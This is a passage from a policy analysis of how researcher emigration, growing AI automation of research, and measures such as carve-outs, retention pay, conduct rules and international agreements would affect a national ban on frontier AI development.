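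The newcomers would be more useful than average researchers because they would know how the leading models were made. If each did the work of five ordinary researchers, effort would rise by about 24 per cent and the laboratory would catch up after 4.8 months. If compute is the bottleneck, as the lower estimate implies, extra researchers would make no difference. On any of these assumptions, the departures would remove only part of the delay, and the rival would have to grow much faster to reach superintelligence sooner than the Americans would have without a ban.

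The ban would also deprive the rival of stronger American models to copy. Leahy and Alfour complain that Chinese companies copy American models by training on their answers, a technique called distillation, and read the key methods in published papers. The six-month estimate may therefore be too short.

These calculations concern when someone builds a dangerous system. If superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, as the treaty's supporters fear, only that date matters, and a halt that gains several months is worthwhile even if emigration takes away a few weeks. Marcus and Castro care more about who leads. They think the ban would give up the American lead even if every researcher stayed, and that emigration would make a bad policy only somewhat worse. Better data on departures would not settle this disagreement.

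### When AI does more of the research

The value of a departing researcher may change as AI systems take over research tasks. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised what Claude led.

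OpenAI announced the same month, in "Research acceleration", that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead, and no outside body produced either measure.

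It might seem that each person matters less as the machines do more, but partial automation can have the opposite effect. Suppose a project takes 100 days of a researcher's time, and AI takes over a share *s* of it at no cost in human time. The researcher can then complete more projects:

projects per researcher = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

At 26 per cent automation, each person completes about 1.35 times as many projects as before, and at 90 per cent, ten times as many. As *s* rises, a laboratory therefore loses more output when one person leaves, until AI can do the whole job and the loss falls to almost nothing. The example exaggerates the gain, since supervision takes time and experiments need chips, but it shows why 26 per cent automation does not make a researcher 26 per cent less valuable.

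Emigrants would leave behind the extra productivity they get from their employer's models and chips. If an Anthropic engineer who directs many copies of Claude moved to Beijing, they would have to use whatever models and chips the new employer had. If American companies kept selling their existing models, a foreign laboratory might subscribe to them and recover some of the lost productivity. A government that wanted to prevent this would need to restrict foreign access, and the June 2026 order showed how clumsily a nationality rule can work.

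If AI systems could do all the research, a rival would gain more from copying a company's model weights than from hiring its staff. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median dates for automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Until that happens, departing researchers are the larger risk, and a plan to limit departures addresses it. Afterwards, data centre security would matter more than any incentives or restrictions governments could apply to engineers.

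### Measures to limit departures

A government could keep other AI work legal and pay for it, which would lower *w*. Marcus recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, under which developers could continue to build narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. They could build more capable and autonomous systems only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control those systems. Unlike a permanent ban, this would give researchers a reason to stay and work on meeting the standard.

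The drawback is that permitted research can weaken the ban. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that training a model equal to GPT-2, released in 2019, now costs about $73, compared with around $43,000 originally. Better chips account for some of the drop, and better methods and software for much of it. If methods continue to improve, training runs below a fixed limit will eventually produce models as capable as those the limit was meant to prevent. Restricting algorithms research, as the draft treaty does, would slow this but would leave more researchers without their usual work, so a government acting alone has to choose between a tighter halt and fewer departures.

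Retention pay is simpler, but most of it would go to people who would have stayed anyway. If paying 1,000 frontier researchers $1 million each cut departures from 100 a year to 50, the government would spend $20 million for each departure it prevented.

Conduct rules, which lower *f*, cost the government little money. US Senator Josh Hawley's proposed *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would prohibit US persons from advancing AI capabilities in China. It would have the same gaps as the chip rule and would not stop an American from joining Mistral. A wider rule would, but it could also make ordinary collaboration with allies a crime.

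The fourth possibility is an agreement with the countries researchers would be likely to move to. Few countries have the compute for frontier work, so agreements with a handful of them could rule out most destinations other than China. If Britain passed its own ban, an engineer could still move to London but could not continue the forbidden work there, and neither government would have to restrict travel. The halting country would have to offer whatever the others wanted in return. Scher and colleagues suggest security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

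Such agreements could also push some people to China. Few researchers without a Chinese first degree show any interest in going there, so most of them would probably give up the work or wait. But a Chinese-born engineer who was determined to continue, and might otherwise have settled in London or Toronto, would probably choose Beijing. Britain and Canada could reduce this risk by offering such engineers visas and well-paid permitted work, which would cost much less than hosting frontier laboratories.
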